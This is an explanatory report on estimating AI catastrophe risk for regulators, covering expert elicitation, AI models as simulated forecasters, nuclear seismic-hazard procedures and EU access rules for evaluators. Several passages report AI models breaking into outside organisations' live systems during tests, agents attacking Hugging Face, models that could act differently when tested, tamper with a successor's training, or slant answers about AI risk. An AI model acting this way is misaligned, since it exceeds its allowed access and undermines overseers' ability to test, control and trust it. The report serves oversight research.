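The organisation SaferAI has tried to turn AI test scores directly into probabilities of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

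For each task, cybersecurity experts assumed that a criminal group's language model could solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimated the chance that the group, having already tricked its way into a large company, would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The researchers told them that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts made a first estimate alone, saw and discussed their colleagues' answers, and then made a final estimate. They had 15 minutes per task.

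The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. These ranges come from very few people. The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered about every task, and discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also noticed that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

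Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups that had the same material. Members of one group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Members of the other group gave lower estimates. They argued, in effect, that real malware development is messy, unlike the neat, isolated puzzles used in contests.

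Discussion made people within a group agree more. On the second-hardest task, three members of the more worried group answered 40%, 55% and 60% before talking and 55%, 60% and 60% after. A researcher who had seen only that group might have thought the experts had nearly settled the question. Running several separate groups is an easy way to check whether a consensus depends on who happened to be in the group.

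SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models whole cyberattacks of nine kinds, each with the same four factors as the hospital example. It splits the chance of success further, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and relates the factors to scores on Cybench and BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one kind of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which let them estimate many more factors than the human panel could cover.

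In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But much of the uncertainty was also about how criminals would behave, which better tests of AI models would do little to resolve. The experts' estimates also spread out as the test tasks became harder, so the panel was least certain about the most capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

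*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, is a similar study of a more destructive kind of attack. It covers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like NotPetya. Cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters estimated the chance that at least one such attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed wide access to AI that can find the rare software flaws such worms need. This sample was also small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help.

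### A number for one model

A regulator can use estimates like these to assess a particular AI model, which it cannot do with a forecast for the whole century. In the pilot, for example, a model that raises the chance of successful malware from 25% to 35% makes that step 1.4 times as likely and, if nothing else changes, increases the expected damage by the same factor. For the hospital attacks, expected damage would rise from $36 million to about $50 million a year. The regulator could attribute the extra $14 million to the model and compare it with the figure for a second model or with a limit on acceptable harm. Developers publish scores for many such tests, though the most revealing results may be confidential.

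The $14 million figure assumes that criminals would otherwise have no comparable help. If an equally capable model is already on sale, releasing another may add very little. If ten companies release similar models, the regulator can't simply add $14 million for each. It has to decide whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with the models people already use.

The tests also become too easy as models improve. By the end of 2025 the best models were solving 82% of Cybench. Once every leading model can solve nearly all the tasks, they will all get about the same score and so about the same estimate of risk, even if one is much more dangerous. The panel would then have to make new estimates based on a harder test.

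Multiplication also assumes that attackers and defenders carry on as before. But hospitals would improve their security after a wave of attacks, and more criminals might join in if the attacks paid well. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots that leave out such reactions. Modelers can add them, but this requires additional uncertain numbers.

Some participants in their workshop also argued that these estimates are best read as lower bounds, because nobody can list every route to harm. A low total may help compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a model is safe. The problem is worst for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. The studies described here also concern much smaller events than the tournament did. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is about 8,000 times smaller than one that kills a tenth of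 humanity, and estimating the probability of the larger one would require further steps about how a disaster grows.

### Who should answer the questions?

Narrow questions require specialised knowledge, and the workshop participants thought that few people know enough about both AI and a subject such as virology or cybersecurity. This may explain why several of the panels were so small. Superforecasters are easier to find, but participants doubted whether they could judge questions such as how much a language model would help with one technical stage of a cyberattack. Superforecasters did come closest to the result of the laboratory trial, which is a reason not to dismiss them. However, this was a single trial of what beginners can do, which a sensible outsider might judge well without knowing much biology.

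Language models could answer thousands of narrow questions at little cost. In the larger cyber study, their probability estimates were close to the human experts', but they often expected AI to increase the number and cost of attacks by much less than the experts did. They were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI, where the experts were least certain. Relying on the models would therefore have produced a lower and more confident estimate of risk. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate, because the models' answers were compared with the experts' guesses and not with outcomes.

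Adding more simulated experts helps less than it might seem, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With ten simulated experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 1.2. Giving each copy a different job title and background may lower the correlation, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

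Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the regulator would be asking AI how dangerous AI is. A model's answers reflect its training, which its developer controls, and a more capable model might recognise why it is being asked and adjust its answer. Officials may also trust a human panel more than a simulated one that performs equally well. Human experts are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues don't want to exclude language models, but they want human supervision and much more testing.

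The best evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions on other subjects. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why early claims that language models had almost matched superforecasters were unreliable. Some studies had too few questions. Others asked about events that the models had already read about in training, or let them find the answer in a web search. ForecastBench, FRI's test, keeps models from looking up or remembering the answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In 2024 the best model on it had a Brier score of 0.122, worse than the superforecasters' 0.096.

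Good Judgment has further objections to FRI's view that newer models have probably caught up with superforecasters. The models answer different questions from the ones superforecasters answered in 2024, so FRI has to adjust the scores for how hard the questions are, which adds uncertainty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. In early 2026, on questions taken from prediction markets, the superforecasters' error was still about a third lower than the best AI entrant's.

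Luck may also help the models, because new ones enter every two weeks and only one has to beat the human score. If 30 entrants each had an independent 3% chance of doing so by luck, there would be a 60% chance that at least one succeeded. Superforecasters on LEAP's panel also raised some of these objections. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the human score by 2028, two years before the experts' median, but many of them added that this would not mean much.

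ForecastBench has no questions about the steps towards a catastrophe, so repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would provide a more relevant comparison. After seeing the first result, the human forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Before the next trial begins, researchers could ask several language models to forecast the same success rates, then score the human and model forecasts against the results.

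## How other regulators use expert judgement of rare disasters

The builders of a nuclear power station need to know how often an earthquake will shake the site hard enough to damage it. Such shaking may come only once in 10,000 years, and seismometers have existed for little more than a century, so estimating its frequency requires judgement. In the 1980s, two large studies asked experts about this hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The experts disagreed within each study, and the two studies' average results also differed significantly. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity-industry research institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which spent four years working out how to run such studies. It reported in 1997, and the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for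 SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) adds lessons from the following 20 years.

### Separating advocates from judges

SSHAC's main idea is that the people who argue for a theory should not also decide how much it counts. "Resource experts" present data, such as a region's earthquake history, without saying what the data imply for the site. "Proponents" argue for a particular model and defend it against questions. "Evaluators" question them, then decide which models to use and how much weight to give each. An evaluator who has published her own model can act as its proponent for one session, provided everyone knows she has changed roles. Some evaluators who did this ended up recommending against their own models.

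The evaluators record their decisions in a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible model with a weight. Suppose they have two models of how shaking fades with distance. One implies that dangerous shaking will occur once in 20,000 years, and the other once in 2,000. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average is 0.7 × 0.00005 + 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.000185 a year, or about once in 5,400 years. The regulator sees both this average and the hazard under the second model, which is almost three times higher.

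Evaluators therefore have to agree on a distribution, but not on which model is right. The distribution must represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the spread of views around it, and the outer limits. If evaluators consider a model indefensible, they must leave it out and explain why, rather than give it a token weight to avoid conflict. The NRC warns that the range tends to be too narrow, because people underestimate their own uncertainty and the published models may not cover every possibility.

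All evaluators work from one shared database. In a full study they also hold three workshops, on the available data, the competing models, and their own preliminary results. SSHAC expects evaluators to learn during the study and to keep revising their models as they do, whereas ordinary elicitation assumes that experts already know enough to answer.

To guard against anchoring, the NRC suggests showing evaluators early results only in relative terms, for example with the main case set to 1. They can then see which assumptions matter without seeing how strong the shaking is in their draft model. Evaluators who knew that figure early might steer the final model towards it, or towards the strength that the plant's design can withstand. In the 2022 AI tournament, by contrast, participants read a list of earlier probability estimates before giving their own.

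A separate panel of reviewers follows the study from the first plan to the final report. They check that the evaluators considered all the relevant data and models, justified their choices and followed the procedure, and they confirm this in a closing letter. They don't have to agree with the evaluators' weights. The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the right range, and adds that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. Trust in a SSHAC study therefore rests on its procedure rather than on a record of accuracy, and a careful team with careful reviewers could still be wrong.

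### Four levels of effort

A small study can follow the same principles as a large one:

| Level | Evaluators | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | About 2 | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | At least 2 | Individual conversations |
| 3 | Teams of 5 or more | About 4 to 7 | Workshops |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts, or 4 to 6 small teams, on each main topic | About 4 to 7 | Workshops |

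At Level 3 the evaluators build one logic tree together, while at Level 4 each expert or team builds its own and a facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. Cost and effort rise most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC has equal confidence in Levels 3 and 4, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for American nuclear plants because it is easier to run.

The NRC uses these studies in its decisions. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, it required the operators of all American nuclear power reactors to reassess the earthquake hazard at their plants, and every plant is now covered by a Level 3 study. The NRC can accept a study, accept it with exceptions or reject it, and following the procedure doesn't guarantee acceptance. Its staff can attend the workshops as observers and ask questions at the end of each day.

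The company that wants the licence normally pays for the SSHAC study. It also appoints the project manager and may suggest who should chair the reviewers, but it may not interfere with the content once the work begins. Participants should disclose conflicts of interest, though these don't automatically exclude them. To control bias, SSHAC relies on separate roles, open records and continuous review much more than on finding people with no connection to the industry.

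### Weighting experts by their test results

SSHAC evaluators judge models by argument. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different approach, the "classical model", in which an analyst tests experts and weights their judgements by the results. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

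Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be those four probabilities and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval. With *N* questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

where an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match worsens. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose intervals were accurate would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst takes from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

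An expert could do well on this score by giving enormously wide ranges, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. The analyst sets a range of plausible answers for each question and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than an even spread. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the range covered by the four intervals, the score for a question is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄).

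Suppose Irene and Jonas each answer ten questions, all with a range from 0 to 100. Irene always puts her three points at 20, 50 and 80. Jonas is more confident and puts his at 40, 50 and 60.

| | Irene | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% point | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95% point | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
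| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 91% | 9% |

Half of the true answers fell outside Jonas's ranges, although he expected only one in ten to do so. His ranges are much narrower than Irene's, but this doesn't make up for his poor calibration. If the analyst then asks about a real danger, and Irene gives it a 2% chance while Jonas gives it 20%, equal weights would produce a combined estimate of 11%, whereas the performance weights would produce about 3.7%.

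Cooke also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. A minimum of 0.05 would exclude Jonas and leave Irene's 2% as the panel's answer. The cut-off makes Cooke's score strictly proper in the long run, as the Brier score is.

With only ten questions, one answer can change the weights substantially, which would give a regulator reason to worry if a licence depended on it. If one of the three values below Jonas's 5% point had fallen between his 5% and 50% points, his calibration score would be 0.10, his weight 43% and the panel's forecast 9.7%.

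### Does the weighting help?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. The clients included the British government, for a study of volcanic eruptions in Iceland, and Japan's nuclear waste organisation, for a study of tectonic hazards. Weighting experts by their performance on the test questions gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. However, this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

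For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would score better in 26 or more studies about one time in 1,000.

But the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about 75% as high. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two fisheries policies may accept slightly worse calibration for a much more precise answer. A regulator of rare disasters mostly cares about the extremes, so an overly narrow range is the most serious mistake for her.

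Earlier checks gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method performs on new questions, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers removed one question at a time and recalculated the weights. Colson and Cooke object that removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the new weights are then used to predict the answer to that same question. The objection is sound, though Cooke developed the method he is defending.

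The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular formula. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Even an analyst who weights her experts equally would want to know whether their 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten or only five. However, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) describes the method as fairly demanding, and much of the effort goes into finding good questions.

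The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, accepts more than one method. Its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation covers Cooke's method, the Sheffield method (in which a facilitator helps a group agree on a distribution), and a version of Delphi, the method that Saeri and colleagues used for their 24 AI risks.

### Britain's risk register

The British government uses estimated likelihoods much more broadly than the NRC does. Its National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact, using expert judgement where records are thin, and the ranking helps determine what the government prepares for. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms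 could spread, so the response to COVID-19 was ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

Ranking pandemics as a high risk was reasonable, since one did come, but the planners made the mistake of preparing for only one kind. A SSHAC-style study might have helped by making them consider several kinds of disease and assign a weight to each, though only if somebody had treated spread without symptoms as a serious possibility.

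Mengesha and colleagues also object that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, or with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The likelihood rule alone wouldn't exclude an AI catastrophe on the panels' figures. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.1% by 2030 is roughly one in 4,500 a year, more than 20 times the minimum. The two-year limit is more likely to exclude it, because both groups place most of the risk much later.

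Mengesha and colleagues would rather identify what a government could do in many different AI emergencies and build the abilities that are useful in most of them. Their trial covered only 13 of 65 such abilities, with at most two ratings each, so it mainly illustrates the idea. With this approach, officials would not have to agree on a probability before acting. But a government with a limited budget also has to choose between preparing for AI emergencies and preparing for floods, which is hard to do without some view of how likely each is.

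### What the AI panels lack

Earthquake evaluators have maps of faults, measurements of the ground under the plant and catalogues of past earthquakes. If important data are missing, the study team can pay a contractor to collect them. AI panels rely on published test scores, incident reports and a few experiments, such as the laboratory trial with novices. They can't normally order a new test of an unreleased model, which would be the nearest equivalent to drilling a borehole at the site.

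Physical models let seismologists divide the problem into parts. They estimate how often each fault produces earthquakes of each size and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the plant, and a computer combines these estimates. The studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered viruses have a similar structure, but the evidence for some of the steps is much weaker. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI, and most panels have asked for the total probability directly.

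Past events help regulators estimate the risk of a disaster worse than any of them. Small earthquakes are common, and seismologists can use the pattern among them to estimate how often large ones occur. AI incidents have begun to accumulate, including the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody knows whether small AI incidents and catastrophes follow a similar shared pattern.

SSHAC also has an official role in decisions. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but another NRC guide accepts the procedure as a way of assessing earthquake hazard for a new plant, and the company, the reviewers and the regulator all know how the result will be used. No AI panel described so far has such a role. This is the easiest of the four conditions to meet, because a regulator could create the role by rule, but doing so wouldn't improve the evidence.

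Experience with other natural hazards suggests caution about copying SSHAC in detail for AI, which is a much less familiar hazard than a volcano. The NRC thinks SSHAC's principles would work for tsunamis and volcanoes, but it reported in 2018 that specialists considered it too early to write detailed instructions for those hazards, because too few people had tried using SSHAC on them.

The separation of roles would be easier to borrow. In the AI debates of 2022 and 2023, the same participants argued for a position and supplied the probabilities. In a SSHAC-style study, the most worried and most sceptical experts would be proponents, and a separate team would question both sides and assign the weights. Superforecasters without a strong prior view might make good evaluators if they had months to learn the subject. They would probably produce a wide distribution, which might describe the state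 of knowledge better than a single median does.

### Could anyone write the test questions?

Cooke's method needs questions that resemble the real one, have numerical answers that the experts don't know, and resolve soon. Organisers could write many such questions about single steps towards a catastrophe. They could ask what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with a new model's help, how many hours a team of professional hackers will need to match an AI agent, or how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime next year. A government institute that tests models could use its own unpublished results and score the panel the same day. It would have to exclude anyone who had seen the results, including employees of the company that developed the model.

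The calibration formula treats each answer as separate evidence, but answers about AI tend to share a cause, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Suppose an expert underestimates the general pace of progress, so five of ten true answers land above her 95% points, two in the interval below her middle value and three in the interval above it. Her calibration score would be about 0.0006, and she would lose nearly all her weight because of what may be a single mistaken belief. Organisers could reduce this problem by mixing questions about AI's abilities with questions about criminals, laboratories, companies and governments.

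The test is also a weak check on very small probabilities, because it measures only whether about one answer in 20 falls beyond each end of an expert's range. It would work best for a panel estimating how much a particular model helps an attacker, since the test questions would be similar to the one the panel has to answer. No near-term question is similar enough to the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity, and forecasters' scores from the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to their views on long-run risk. Organisers could still use a test for that question to find panellists whose ranges are far too narrow and show them their results before they answer. They would have little basis for using it to give either the sceptics or the worried experts more weight.

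## What panels can offer a regulator without access to the models

Besides test scores and incident reports, outsiders rely mostly on "system cards", in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. They usually can't see unreleased models, how a company uses AI internally, or test results it doesn't publish, and better test questions would not give a panel this evidence.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why these gaps matter. Some of the worst dangers may arise inside a company long before it releases a model, for instance if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Others depend as much on the company's staff as on the model, including whether staff monitor every AI agent and how they respond when one misbehaves. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo tests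 models for deception and was seeking more access for itself when it made this argument, but the events of 2026 support the argument.

By the time LEAP's ninth wave closed in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into at least one outside organisation's systems during a test, but the public didn't know. Anthropic seems to have found out only when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the review found three cases in which a configuration error had left a test connected to the internet and a model had entered another organisation's live systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April. The panel therefore lacked a relevant fact, but access to Anthropic's files would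 have helped only if someone had thought to search them.

### What regulators can demand

European regulators now have a legal right to see much more than any panel can. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds that this access can include everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

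By the end of November, the Commission appeared to have used only its power to request information. It sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies did report incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

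The AI Act may not cover the period that matters most. Hardwareluxx reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and that specialists doubt it applies to these incidents. But a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, politicians and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including safety test results.

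California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records, but usually long after a panel would have needed them.

### What developers have offered

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and have kept that promise to different degrees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their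 findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

OpenAI announced four narrower projects in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal staff messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it expects to deepen the relationships and that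 evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Both schemes are voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and that a group of evaluators has publicly argued against such commercial ties.

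A regulator can learn a lot about one company from embedded evaluators, but their findings will be hard to compare if each team has different access and a different assignment. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on how much access evaluators should have and when a company may redact their reports. Its *Call for participants* also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

### Briefing a panel in confidence

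A regulator that obtains confidential information could share some of it with a panel. Suppose it wants to know the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will do $10 billion of damage next year. It recruits 40 panellists who have no ties to developers and who sign confidentiality agreements. All 40 first answer from public sources. The regulator then picks 20 at random to spend a day in a secure room with unpublished test results and incident records, while the other 20 spend the day rereading the public evidence. Both groups answer again:

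| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw confidential evidence | 2% | 5% |
| Saw public evidence only | 2% | 2.5% |

Judging by the second group, another day of thinking explains only half a percentage point of the first group's increase, so most of the increase probably comes from the confidential evidence. Each group has only 20 people, so the regulator should check how many individuals changed their estimates before trusting the medians.

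The EU already has some of the necessary rules. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must protect confidential information and follow security procedures. Before appointing them, the Commission considers any contracts they have had with developers over at least the past 12 months. The Commission also has a scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further selection procedure. These arrangements make the panel the closest existing body to a briefed forecasting panel, although neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires it to estimate probabilities.

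Whoever writes the briefing could steer the result. An official could say that Anthropic's review found three break-ins at real organisations, or that it found a problem in about one test run in 47,000. Both are accurate, but the first would probably alarm people more. A second team should therefore check the briefing for omissions, as reviewers do in earthquake studies.

Publishing the panel's estimate also has risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors. If a panel's estimate for one company's model tripled after a confidential briefing, readers would learn that the evidence was alarming and might guess why. The regulator could delay publication or publish only a range, but the public would then be less able to judge the estimate.

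### The world, a developer and a model

A probability of AI catastrophe can refer to the whole world, to one developer, or to one model. Suppose that a panel somehow knew the following about a company called Acme:

| Quantity | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe, whoever's models cause it | 0.1% |
| A catastrophe in which Acme's models play a leading part | 0.05% |
| Fall in the world's risk if Acme closed | 0.02% |
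| Rise in the world's risk if Acme released its newest model | 0.005% |

Acme seems responsible for half of the danger (0.05%), but closing it would remove only a fifth (0.02%), because many of its customers, including the dangerous ones, would switch to its competitors. A regulator might use the first figure to decide whom to hold liable and the second to decide whether to revoke a licence. A regulator couldn't tell from either figure whether Acme should release the new model.

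A developer also poses risks that don't depend on any single release. Thieves could steal its models, or its own AI agents could cause harm while doing internal research. A company with mediocre models and poor security might be more dangerous than one with better models and careful staff.

Existing panels have estimated only the risk to the world, apart from the small studies of how much a model with certain abilities would help an attacker. The 2022 tournament and LEAP asked about AI in general, and their panellists had no detailed knowledge of each company's security or internal practices. Estimates for individual companies would also create worse conflicts of interest, because a panellist from one laboratory would be rating her employer's competitors. A regulator also cannot divide the world's risk equally among developers, because the most careful company would get the same share as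 the most reckless.

A panel could still help with the second number by assuming that AI causes a disaster by 2030 and estimating the chance that each company's models played a leading part. The panellists would not need to agree on the total risk. But without confidential information, their estimates might mostly reflect each company's market share and reputation.

### Applying a limit

Suppose a regulator decides that the world should accept at most a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe per year. The tournament's panels gave probabilities for the 78 years to 2100, so the regulator has to convert them. If the yearly risk is constant and the total probability is *P*, the yearly risk is

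1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/78).

The superforecasters' median of 2.13% works out to about 0.03% a year, and the experts' 12% to about 0.16%. Only the superforecasters' figure is within the limit. If the regulator lowers the limit to 0.01%, both figures exceed it.

A limit of 0.1% a year is at the lenient end of what British nuclear regulators tolerate. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives a random person a one-in-ten chance of dying, so the limit allows each person a risk of death of one in 10,000 a year. The regulators consider any higher risk from a plant unacceptable. They regard a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable, which would require a limit of 0.001%.

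However, the panels didn't expect a constant risk. At 0.03% a year, the superforecasters should have given about a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but their median was 0.01%. For the experts, a constant rate implies 1.3% by 2030, compared with their actual 0.35%. Their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply these average yearly risks:

| Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.001% | 0.04% |
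| 2030 to 2050 | 0.036% | 0.24% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.028% | 0.15% |

Until 2030, both groups' estimates are within the 0.1% limit, and the superforecasters' are also within the 0.01% limit. After 2030, the experts' estimates exceed 0.1%. A regulator who used the constant rate would therefore have reached a different decision under either limit. LEAP's 2026 medians for 2030 imply about 0.02% a year for superforecasters and 0.07% for experts, so both groups' estimates are now within the 0.1% limit but above the 0.01% limit.

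Yearly figures also make regulators more likely to wait until the risk is high before acting. That makes sense in aviation, where most of the danger from a flight ends when the plane lands. But a decision to allow an AI technology in 2027 may add to the danger in 2040, when the decision could be much harder to reverse. The regulator could instead ask the panel how much a decision made now would change the total risk through 2050.

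### How independent are the panels?

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 debate and suggested many of its worried participants, also funds research on AI safety, and a finding that AI is dangerous would help justify that spending. But FRI published the sceptics' very low estimates alongside the worried group's, so there is little sign that the funding led it to suppress inconvenient answers. The funding may have had more influence on which questions the researchers asked, since a funder worried about unemployment or surveillance would probably not have made extinction the main subject.

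The industry's presence on LEAP's panel could push the estimate in the opposite direction. Anthropic thinks that people who evaluate a company shouldn't own shares in it, and some of LEAP's members work for the leading developers. In the panel's second wave, 57 of the 277 experts came from industry. If all 57 had given dishonestly low answers, the panel's median would have been the 82nd-lowest of the other 220 answers, or roughly their 37th percentile. A regulator can check for this by calculating the median with and without industry members.

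The fall in the expert median suggests that recruitment through effective altruism affected the 2022 experts more than LEAP's. Nobody knows how far worried activists or optimistic employees are from the truth, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the two groups cancel each other out. It could avoid relying on one community by drawing panellists at random from a broad list of qualified people.

Even a panel with no financial or social ties to the developers depends on them for information. If a company publishes only its reassuring test results, independent panellists may honestly reach the conclusion the company wants. The regulator could reduce this problem by telling the panel which tests each company refused to publish.

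### The case against using these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose any use of these numbers in public policy, though they don't object to their use in academic research. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

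One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers, but no past event resembles the loss of control over a superhuman AI. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too different to be informative.

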